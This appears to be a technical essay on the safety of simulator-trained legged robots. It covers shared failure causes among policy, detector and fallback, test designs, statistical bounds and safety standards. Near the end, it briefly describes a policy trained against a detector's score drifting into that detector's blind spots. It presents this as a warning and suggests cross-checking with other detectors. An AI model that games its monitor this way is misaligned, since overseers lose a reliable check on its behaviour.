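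The test favours prediction error, as Or says, because every alteration broke the match between command and motion. The result for the combined score is useful because it shows that adding an independent but weak signal can make a detector worse if it raises an alarm whenever any signal is high.

A real check against a law needs metres, seconds and sometimes masses. On level ground, the friction limit becomes

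$$a_h \le \mu\,(g + a_v)$$

where $a_h$ and $a_v$ are the horizontal and upward accelerations of the robot's centre of mass. The mass cancels out, so an error in the robot description file can't affect this limit. Suppose a robot must be able to stop within 0.6 metres. With a pessimistic $\mu$ of 0.3 and no vertical acceleration, it can brake at 2.9 metres per second squared, and its speed must stay below $\sqrt{2 \times 2.9 \times 0.6}$, or about 1.9 metres per second. Somebody still had to choose 0.3, but this is one number that a person can check with a spring scale.

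A second limit is that a passive floor can't add energy to the robot over a whole stride on level ground. If a simulated robot gains more energy than its motors supplied, it is exploiting a fault in the physics engine.

Both checks are weak against foam because a foot sinking into foam obeys the laws of mechanics. Those laws can rule out only motions that no floor could produce. They are therefore better for limiting what the fallback may rely on than for detecting unfamiliar conditions.

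### Sensors, mechanisms and people

Measuring a quantity with a new sensor removes the assumption the robot used to infer it. Acosta and colleagues fed their physics engines the measured torques of Cassie's motors instead of the torques the controller requested, which removed the motor delay from the comparison. They also had to shift Cassie's estimated height by up to 2 centimetres so that its feet touched the ground at the right moment. An error that size makes it hard to detect a foot sinking 3 centimetres into foam.

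A small range finder under the body would measure the sinking directly. The leg joints give the distance from the body to the sole, and the range finder gives the distance to the surface. On a hard floor the two distances are the same. On foam the joints might give 30 centimetres and the range finder 27, and the difference is how far the foot has sunk. The check doesn't use a simulator, though it still relies on the joint readings. Long grass would produce the same kind of difference as foam, so the robot would stop on a lawn it could have crossed.

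A mechanism can protect the robot even when the software is wrong. Doubling the area of the soles halves the pressure on the ground, so the foot sinks less and the policy may never reach a state it can't handle. A governor in the motor drives caps the speed whatever the policy commands. Mechanisms can still inherit simulator errors through their design. If an engineer uses simulated impact forces to size the padding on a humanoid's hips, the padding depends on the same contact model as the policy, novelty detector and fallback.

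A human supervisor is the only source that doesn't depend on the team having already listed the hazards. But if the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a stumble and press a button, the ANYmal in Singh's recordings would take five more footfalls in that time. Having a person walk the route beforehand and write down what the floors are made of is probably better. This takes an hour or two, but the record won't include later changes, such as a mat that somebody lays down a month afterward.

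### When an independent source makes things worse

A more independent simulator can be a worse choice if it models the robot less accurately. Bullet would have been more independent for Cassie than a second engine resembling MuJoCo, but it has no built-in way to represent the inertia of motors and gearboxes, which matters a lot on that robot, and Acosta and colleagues left it out. A fallback trained in Bullet would have differed from the policy by getting this inertia wrong where the policy had it right.

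The usual drawback of an independent detector is needless stops. In the invented example from the estimate of harm per run, the independent detector prevented about 0.0016 harms per run. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 run out of 20, it does more harm than good when more than about 3% of needless switches to the fallback hurt somebody or break something. The rate is far lower than that for a wheeled robot that simply stops, but may well be higher for a humanoid on a staircase.

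No one knows how accurate the independent model has to be, according to an argmin post. In a comparison it cites for self-driving cars, a crude model that ignored forces and updated slowly did as well as a more accurate one. But a model must be right "in exactly the right places", and it is usually impossible to know beforehand which places those are. Two systems can behave almost identically until a controller is attached and then behave quite differently.

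The same uncertainty supports the case for sharing one simulator. If nobody can say how good a second model must be, a team might reasonably spend its time on the first. *Point Bridge* (2026) argues that matching a simulator to reality takes so much manual work that it limits how many tasks a team can cover, and that simulated data need not match reality perfectly when mixed with real data. However, a detector's model only has to predict one step ahead on ordinary floors, which is easier than simulating a robot well enough to train a policy, and the team can measure how accurate those predictions are.

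### A decision procedure, worked on the foam-floor robot

The procedure starts from the traced table and buys one source at a time:

1. List the rows that the policy shares with the detector, and separately those it shares with the fallback. Put at the top the rows where an error would defeat the component.
2. If a shared error is already known, correct it in the simulator before buying anything.
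3. For each candidate source, count the shared rows it would replace, and estimate its price, including upkeep and needless stops.
4. Strike out any source that wouldn't register the effect, or would register it too late for the fallback to act.
5. Buy the cheapest source per row replaced, first for whichever backup is weaker. Then do the same for the other, because a failure is stopped only if both work.
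6. Redo the table. The new component brings entries of its own.

Suppose the inspection robot walks at an easy pace. Its policy, its detector (a safety value function) and its learned recovery policy all come from one simulator with rigid floors. The three components share all eight rows of the trace and the live sensor readings, for a total of nine shared items. The prices below are invented.

| Source | Shared rows it replaces | What stays shared | Price |
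|---|---|---|---|
| Second engine, same description file | Part of one: the contact solver | Nearly everything, including the hard floor | 15 days |
| Second engine with soft floors | Contact model, and the hard-floor assumption | Robot description, motors, live readings | 20 days |
| Recordings on ordinary floors, for a new detector | Seven: all but assumptions and live readings | Sensors, and the kinds of floor visited | 4 days |
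| Slow crouch, as a new fallback | Six: all but description, assumptions and live readings | The floor must bear the robot | 2 days |
| Range finder under the body | Part of two: live readings and the hard-floor assumption | Joint readings | 3 days |
| Person who walks the route | Assumptions, for what is visible that day | Everything else | Half a day |

The team can rule out the second engine with the same description file first, because it also models the floor as rigid. Having someone walk the route is the cheapest option and would find this mat, which the team could then add to the simulator. But the procedure also has to cover whatever the walk misses.

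The recordings are clearly the best choice for the detector. The team replaces the safety value function with a model that predicts the body's motion after each footfall. They fit the model to recordings of ordinary walking with small random variations in the commands, and the detector raises an alarm when the prediction error is large. This detector needs no examples of failure, so the team can drop the row for failure labels. The crouch is the best choice for the fallback because it depends very little on the simulator. The detector and the fallback take six days in total.

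The alarm threshold must be high enough that false alarms don't make the robot unbearable to work with. In the earlier example, the random error was 0.4 centimetres per footfall and the threshold was about 1 centimetre, so about 1% of normal footfalls would set off the alarm. At one footfall every 0.27 seconds, that is a false alarm about every 27 seconds. A 20-minute route has about 4,400 footfalls, so limiting needless crouches to one in ten routes means allowing one false alarm in 44,000 footfalls. If the error follows a bell curve, the threshold must be about 1.6 centimetres. Foam that adds 3 centimetres would still cross it at nearly every step. Large errors are more common in practice than a bell curve predicts, so the team should check the false alarm rate on recordings. Ten routes, or more than three hours of walking, would contain only about one false alarm, which is too few to estimate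 the rate, so a couple of days of walking would be more sensible.

The answer changes if the robot has to run, because crouching from a run isn't safe and the two-day fallback is ruled out. The team then has to either train a recovery policy on soft floors, which would take perhaps 20 days in the second engine, or cap the robot's speed on any floor nobody has surveyed. The cap takes almost no work to build but may slow the robot's work a great deal.

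The live readings are still shared, so the range finder is the next purchase if the budget allows. If the team later uses the same recordings to improve the policy, the detector's model and the policy will share training data again. Somebody then has to mark that row, which is the last step of the procedure and is easy to skip.

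## Testing for joint failure and judging a claim of independence

The inspection robot's new detector learned from recordings and its new fallback is a slow crouch, so its team may want to claim that the backups don't share the policy's mistakes about the floor. A trace with different entries supports that claim but doesn't prove it, since even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed together. To find out how often the backups fail along with the policy, someone has to make the policy fail and count the joint failures.

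### The removed-effect test

Nobody can test a simulator for a missing effect that nobody has noticed. But a team can create a gap on purpose, by deleting an effect that its simulator does contain and letting the complete simulator stand in for the real world. Soft ground is one candidate. Others are joint play, the slack between gear teeth that lets a joint move freely for a moment when the motor reverses, and motor heating, which weakens the motors during a long walk. The test goes like this:

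1. Delete one effect from the simulator.
2. Build the policy, detector and fallback in the reduced simulator, including the failure labels and alarm thresholds. Then freeze all three.
3. Restore the effect. Start 2,000 runs with the backups switched off and record which ones end in harm. These are the policy failures.
4. Repeat the same 2,000 runs, from the same starting conditions, with the backups on, and count the joint failures.
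5. Keep the policy, replace the detector, the fallback or both with versions from another source, and repeat step 4.
6. Repeat step 4 once more with backups built in the complete simulator.

Here, unlike on hardware, the team sees every run both with and without the backups, so it can separate needed activations from needless ones.

Step 6 is easy to leave out, but without it the joint failures could have another explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy fails in 400 of the 2,000 runs on soft ground.

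| Backups | Joint failures, out of 400 policy failures |
|---|---|
| Both from the reduced simulator | 360 |
| Detector from another source | 290 |
| Both from other sources | 220 |
| Both from the complete simulator | 200 |

Even backups trained on soft ground fail in half of the runs, presumably because a robot already stumbling on foam is hard to save. The missing effect therefore accounts for about 160 of the 360 joint failures, and the backups from other sources avoid 140 of those.

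In a test run entirely in simulation, recordings of the robot in the complete simulator replace hardware recordings, and they must come only from places a real team would have visited. If the real robot has never walked on foam, the recordings must not include any. Joint play is different because it is present wherever the robot goes, so every recording contains it. A detector that is trained on these recordings and compares predictions with measurements will treat joint play as normal and raise no alarm, even if the policy, which never trained with it, keeps falling. The detector from the reduced simulator might do better here, because joint play would make the measurements differ from its predictions. A team that tests only soft ground would miss this weakness of recordings.

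The team should also test each effect across its whole range of strengths. If the policy begins to fail when the robot's feet sink 2 centimetres and the detector responds reliably only from 3 centimetres, joint failures will cluster between those depths, and a test at 5 centimetres would find almost none. For motor heating, the team should vary the length of the run, since a 20-second run ends before the motors get warm. It should train each component several times from different random starts, because one lucky training run can hide a weakness.

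The test covers only effects that someone thought of, since nobody can delete an effect that was never in the simulator. A team has to argue by analogy from the deleted effects to the ones it doesn't know about. The analogy is better if an outsider picks the effect and tells the team only after step 2. Even then, surviving all six of six deletions would be weak evidence. If the six were a random sample of all the effects a simulator might lack, the design could still fail on up to 39% of them at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because effects that people know how to simulate are probably milder than the rest.

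### A certificate from one simulator

The closest published experiments cover only part of this test. Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone experiment tested a detector and a fallback together, but without failure counts. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) tested policies alone, though in two simulators and on real hardware.

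Curcio and colleagues trained a neural network to fly a four-rotor drone in the PyBullet simulator, then checked it by *statistical model checking*, which means sampling random scenarios and stopping when enough have passed. A policy that passed had, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of breaking a safety limit or falling short of a promised level of performance. That takes about 459 scenarios without a violation, since $0.99^{459} \approx 0.01$. Each time a policy passed, they widened the range of starting states and trained again, until the range had 224 times its original volume.

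Curcio and colleagues then moved policies to Gazebo, a second simulator, which the drone's manufacturer had configured to resemble the real machine. The two policies from the first stage of training had passed the check in PyBullet, but neither could complete the course in Gazebo. They attribute this to the small range of states in which those policies had trained, which is plausible because flying from waypoint to waypoint could easily take a drone outside that range. The change of simulator may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. In either case, a certificate from one simulator covers only the scenarios sampled there.

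Their final policies are evidence for the other side. They completed the course on the real drone even with a high-power fan blowing at it, though they had not been trained with one. A linear controller with a mathematical guarantee, the kind of simple controller a designer might choose as a fallback, failed in the fan's wind. Its guarantee depended on a simplified model that did not match the real drone in the wind.

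### What hardware trials can establish

Suppose a robot completes $n$ runs without harm. If its true rate of harm were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 harmless runs, $p$ is just under 1%. The same formula works for any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a detector catches a policy failure. If it catches 29 out of 29, its miss rate is below 10% at 95% confidence, because a detector that missed 10% of failures would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$).

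| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no bad outcome | Trials needed with one bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Limiting the rate of harm requires counting harmless runs, while testing the backups requires counting policy failures, which are much scarcer. If the policy fails once in 100 runs, 300 runs contain about three failures. If the backups stopped all three, the team has shown that harm is rarer than 1%, which may be all it needs. But it has shown very little about the backups, which could still let through as many as 63% of policy failures. This matters if the robot moves to a site where the policy fails more often. At the normal rate, collecting 29 policy failures would take about 2,900 runs.

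Even a moderately large set of failures leaves the true share of joint failures quite uncertain. Five of RoboMonitor's 18 policy failures were joint failures, which is compatible with a true share as high as 50%.

Multiplying an upper bound on the policy's failure rate by an upper bound on the share of those failures that the backups let through gives an upper bound on the rate of harm. If the policy fails in at most 2% of runs and the backups let through at most 10% of those failures, harm occurs in at most 0.2% of runs. Showing this directly would take about 1,500 harmless runs. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product is only 90%. The product applies to real use only if the failures in the test resemble the ones that occur there.

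### Provoking policy failures safely

Waiting for failures takes too long, so the team has to cause them. One method is to damage the policy, as Feng and colleagues did in simulation. Loading an early version of the network or delaying its sensor readings quickly makes the robot stumble, but on a floor that the simulator represents well, so these tests measure how the backups handle ordinary failures. To learn about physics missing from the simulator, the team has to leave the policy alone and change the robot's surroundings or body, with foam mats, wet tiles, loose gravel, a sloshing water tank as payload, or motors that have already run for half an hour.

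A workable sequence for a legged robot is:

1. Hang a slack harness from an overhead rail, so that it catches the robot in a fall but doesn't hold it up while it walks.
2. Start on thin foam at low speed, and increase the depth and speed until the policy fails in about half of the runs. Then 29 failures take roughly 58 runs instead of 2,900.
3. Fix the conditions and the software version. Runs from the search in step 2 don't count.
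4. Run the detector silently while the policy carries on until the harness catches the robot. This shows whether the alarm came and how long before the fall.
5. Switch the fallback on and repeat the runs.

The harness can distort the results by going tight too soon and acting as an extra fallback. The team should therefore put a force sensor on the rope and count a run as harmful if the rope carries a substantial share of the robot's weight. A detector might also respond to the tug on the rope instead of the foam.

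The formula assumes that trials are independent. Twenty-nine stumbles on one mat in one afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated 29 times, and they provide little evidence about a different foam. Varying the mats, loads and days helps. Counting each type of cause separately also helps, because the backups' success depends so much on why the policy failed. If each of four types of cause needs its own 10% bound, the team needs 116 failures.

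Simulated runs can reduce the number of hardware trials needed, but they help least where the simulator is wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method that repeats some hardware trials in simulation, averages the difference in outcome, and uses that average to correct the result of a much larger set of simulated trials. For policies that handle objects, this reduced hardware effort by 20% to 25%. But suppose that simulation predicts harm in 0.5% of 10,000 runs, and that in 50 paired trials the real robot comes to harm three times and the simulated one never does. The correction is then 6 percentage points, and it is as uncertain as an estimate from 50 hardware trials alone. The method reduces hardware effort when simulated failures coincide with real ones, and they can't coincide when the simulator lacks the physics that causes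 the real failures.

### Bounding the simulator's error from real samples

Another approach measures how wrong the simulator is, then tests the robot's controller in a simulator that is allowed to be that wrong. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, worked it out for small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and for a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a *unicycle*, a point that moves forward and turns. For a starting state $x_0$ and a command $u$, the error of the model is

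$$e(x_0, u) = \lVert O(x_0, u) - \hat f(x_0, u) \rVert$$

where $O$ is the state that the real robot reaches a moment later and $\hat f$ is the model's prediction. Their method is:

1. Draw $N$ random pairs of starting position and command, try each on the real robot, and record the error.
2. Take the largest error, $\Lambda$.
3. In simulation, add a random disturbance of size up to $\Lambda$ at every step.
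4. Run the controller in this noisy simulator on random tasks, and keep it only if it passes them all.

The guarantee in step 2 uses the same calculation as the harmless runs. With confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, a new error drawn in the same way will be no larger than $\Lambda$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. On the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound that holds for at least 99.5% of errors at 95% confidence. On the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound that holds for at least 97%. In step 4, 300 simulated runs showed, again at 95% confidence, that at least 99% of runs would do at least as well as the worst of them. The controllers then succeeded in all 40 randomized hardware tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one.

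Akella and colleagues checked two of these bounds against much larger samples, 2,400 real errors and 20,000 simulated runs, and both held. The larger simulated sample also answers the objection that the accepted controller settings may have passed by luck. They had tried at least ten sets of settings before accepting one, and if each unsuitable set had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one in ten passing would be up to 40%.

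The hardware tests are weaker evidence than their perfect score suggests. Forty successes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%, and ten are consistent with up to 26%. The bound also applies only to single steps. If errors were independent, a run of 200 steps at 99.5% per step would have a 63% chance of at least one error above the bound. One brief error may not matter, but a lasting one might. The random disturbances in step 3 partly cancel out, whereas the errors from foam add up.

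The main limitation is where the samples came from. The proof assumes that Akella and colleagues drew them independently from one fixed distribution, and that later errors come from that distribution too. They sent each robot to random positions on a laboratory floor and gave it random commands. If the four-legged robot walked onto foam, its errors would come from a different distribution, and the 97% would no longer apply. A team could take samples on foam, but only if it anticipated that surface. The samples also didn't include a robot in the middle of a fall, so the bound doesn't cover the moments when a fallback has to work.

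Later work replaces the single number with a function, so that the allowance can be small in easy states and larger in difficult ones. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) describes a function of state and command, with a guarantee it calls 100% correct, and a controller tested in detailed simulators. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network for the function. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), the guarantee is again probabilistic, and it depends on a limit on how quickly the gap can change between neighbouring states. Such a limit is hard to justify for a walking robot, because a small difference in foot height determines whether the foot touches the ground.

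### What the standards require

Safety standards have dealt with shared causes for decades, mostly in electrical and mechanical hardware. Four are especially relevant:

- **ISO 13849-1** (2023 edition) covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Designers of circuits with two channels score them against a table of protective measures worth 100 points, and need 65. Diversity, meaning different technologies, designs or physical principles, earns 20 points. A circuit without any diversity can therefore still score 80. Two channels on different processors would probably earn the 20 points even if both ran networks from one simulator.
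- **IEC 61508** (2010 edition, with a revision in preparation) is the general standard for functional safety. An annex offers a scoring method for the shared fraction in the beta-factor model, and its results range from about 0.5% to 10%. The invented example had 85%. The method is for random hardware failures, and the standard's defence against design errors consists of development practices, not a number.
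- **ISO 26262** (2018 edition), for road vehicles, calls for a *dependent failure analysis*. Engineers look for single causes that defeat several parts, and for failures that spread from one part to another. Development faults and shared inputs both count. A shared simulator fits under the first, and the ray-prediction network in Agile But Safe under the second, provided that somebody thinks of listing them.
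- **SAE ARP4761**, revised as ARP4761A in 2023, describes safety assessment for aircraft. Its *common mode analysis* starts from the fault tree. Wherever the tree multiplies two probabilities because both failures must happen, analysts check that the failures really are independent, going through design, manufacture, maintenance and the environment. For a robot, the first entry to check would be "policy fails and detector misses".

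None of these four mentions a shared simulator or shared training data as a cause to look for, but a reviewer can extend their lists. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. It points out that data determine how a learned component behaves, much as instructions determine how ordinary software behaves. If a checklist asks about common software, a reviewer of learned components should therefore also ask about common training data and the simulator that generated them. The white paper covers only learning from labelled examples before deployment and leaves out reinforcement learning, which most simulator-trained policies use.

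ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it offers guidance and doesn't set requirements. The table of contents from Standards Australia includes headings for virtual and physical testing, for supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and for "Redundancy, ensemble concepts and diversity". Advice on shared training data would most naturally appear under the last heading, though the heading doesn't mention it.

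A more formal series, TS 22440, is meant to follow the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The last category seems to include a detector or fallback trained inside a world model. The series was still in preparation in 2026, and the comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which gives example applications, closed on 11 April.

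ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration, and both parts have 2025 editions. A proposal published by BSI for a new standard on balancing robots says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will apply to legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It is a committee draft, and its public abstract mentions neither simulators nor training data. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that the panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. A separate committee draft, ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, sets requirements for training, validation and test data throughout their life. Its abstract mentions quality, security and privacy, but not whether two components may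 learn from the same data.

Until these documents are finished, a robot team could satisfy the shared-cause provisions of the older standards without anyone checking where its novelty detector's training data came from.

### Questions for a claim of independence

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, including runtime monitors. The checks that need the fewest resources take their score from the model the robot already runs, so they give a high score to any failure that the model doesn't recognise. The paper proposes nine measurements that would let outsiders judge a checking method, and several of the questions below come from them.

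1. *How many times has the policy failed on hardware with the backups running, and why did it fail each time?* "500 hours without an incident" is not an answer, because the policy may not have failed in those hours. The team should report counts for each cause, with missed failures separate from needless alarms.

2. *Where does each part's knowledge of the physics come from?* "The detector uses a different network" or "runs on its own chip" should not satisfy, since neither changes what the detector learned about the floor. "An engineer set the threshold by hand" needs a follow-up about what the engineer was looking at.

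3. *Who chose the test conditions, and when?* If the team picked them after seeing early results, or used the same runs to choose between versions of the detector, the sample-size arithmetic no longer applies. Conditions from outsiders, chosen after the software is frozen, are much better evidence.

4. *What happened in the removed-effect test, and which effects did it cover?* "We have since added soft ground to the simulator" describes a useful repair, but says nothing about the next missing effect. "The policy's reward had levelled off in training" isn't an answer either. In the drone study, four policies trained by standard methods all reached similar rewards, and they broke safety limits in between 5% and 48% of simulated scenarios.

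5. *Did anyone use the detector's score to train the policy?* "Yes, and now it hardly ever raises an alarm" is a bad sign. Training against a detector rewards behaviour that the detector approves of, including behaviour it approves of by mistake, so the policy can move into the detector's blind spots. This makes the two dependent even if they started from unrelated sources. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with other detectors that had no part in it. If the training detector's approval rises from 60% to 90% of runs and that of the others from 60% to 70%, only a third of the gain is confirmed.

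6. *Which version of the policy did the team test?* "The previous one, and the new one is better" should not satisfy. Besides moving the policy's failures, retraining changes its runs, so a threshold that the team calibrated on the old runs loses its guarantee.

7. *Which tests gave bad results, and why did the team set them aside?* "That instrument is less precise than the simulator" is the reasoning with which Perkin-Elmer's staff explained away the Hubble mirror's error.

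8. *Does the claim need independence at all?* For a limit of 1 harmful run in 100, a team with a shared simulator can answer no and show 300 harmless runs in the conditions of use. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, direct testing would take about 300,000 runs. The claim then depends on multiplying failure rates, and every factor needs evidence from failures that the simulator could not have produced.
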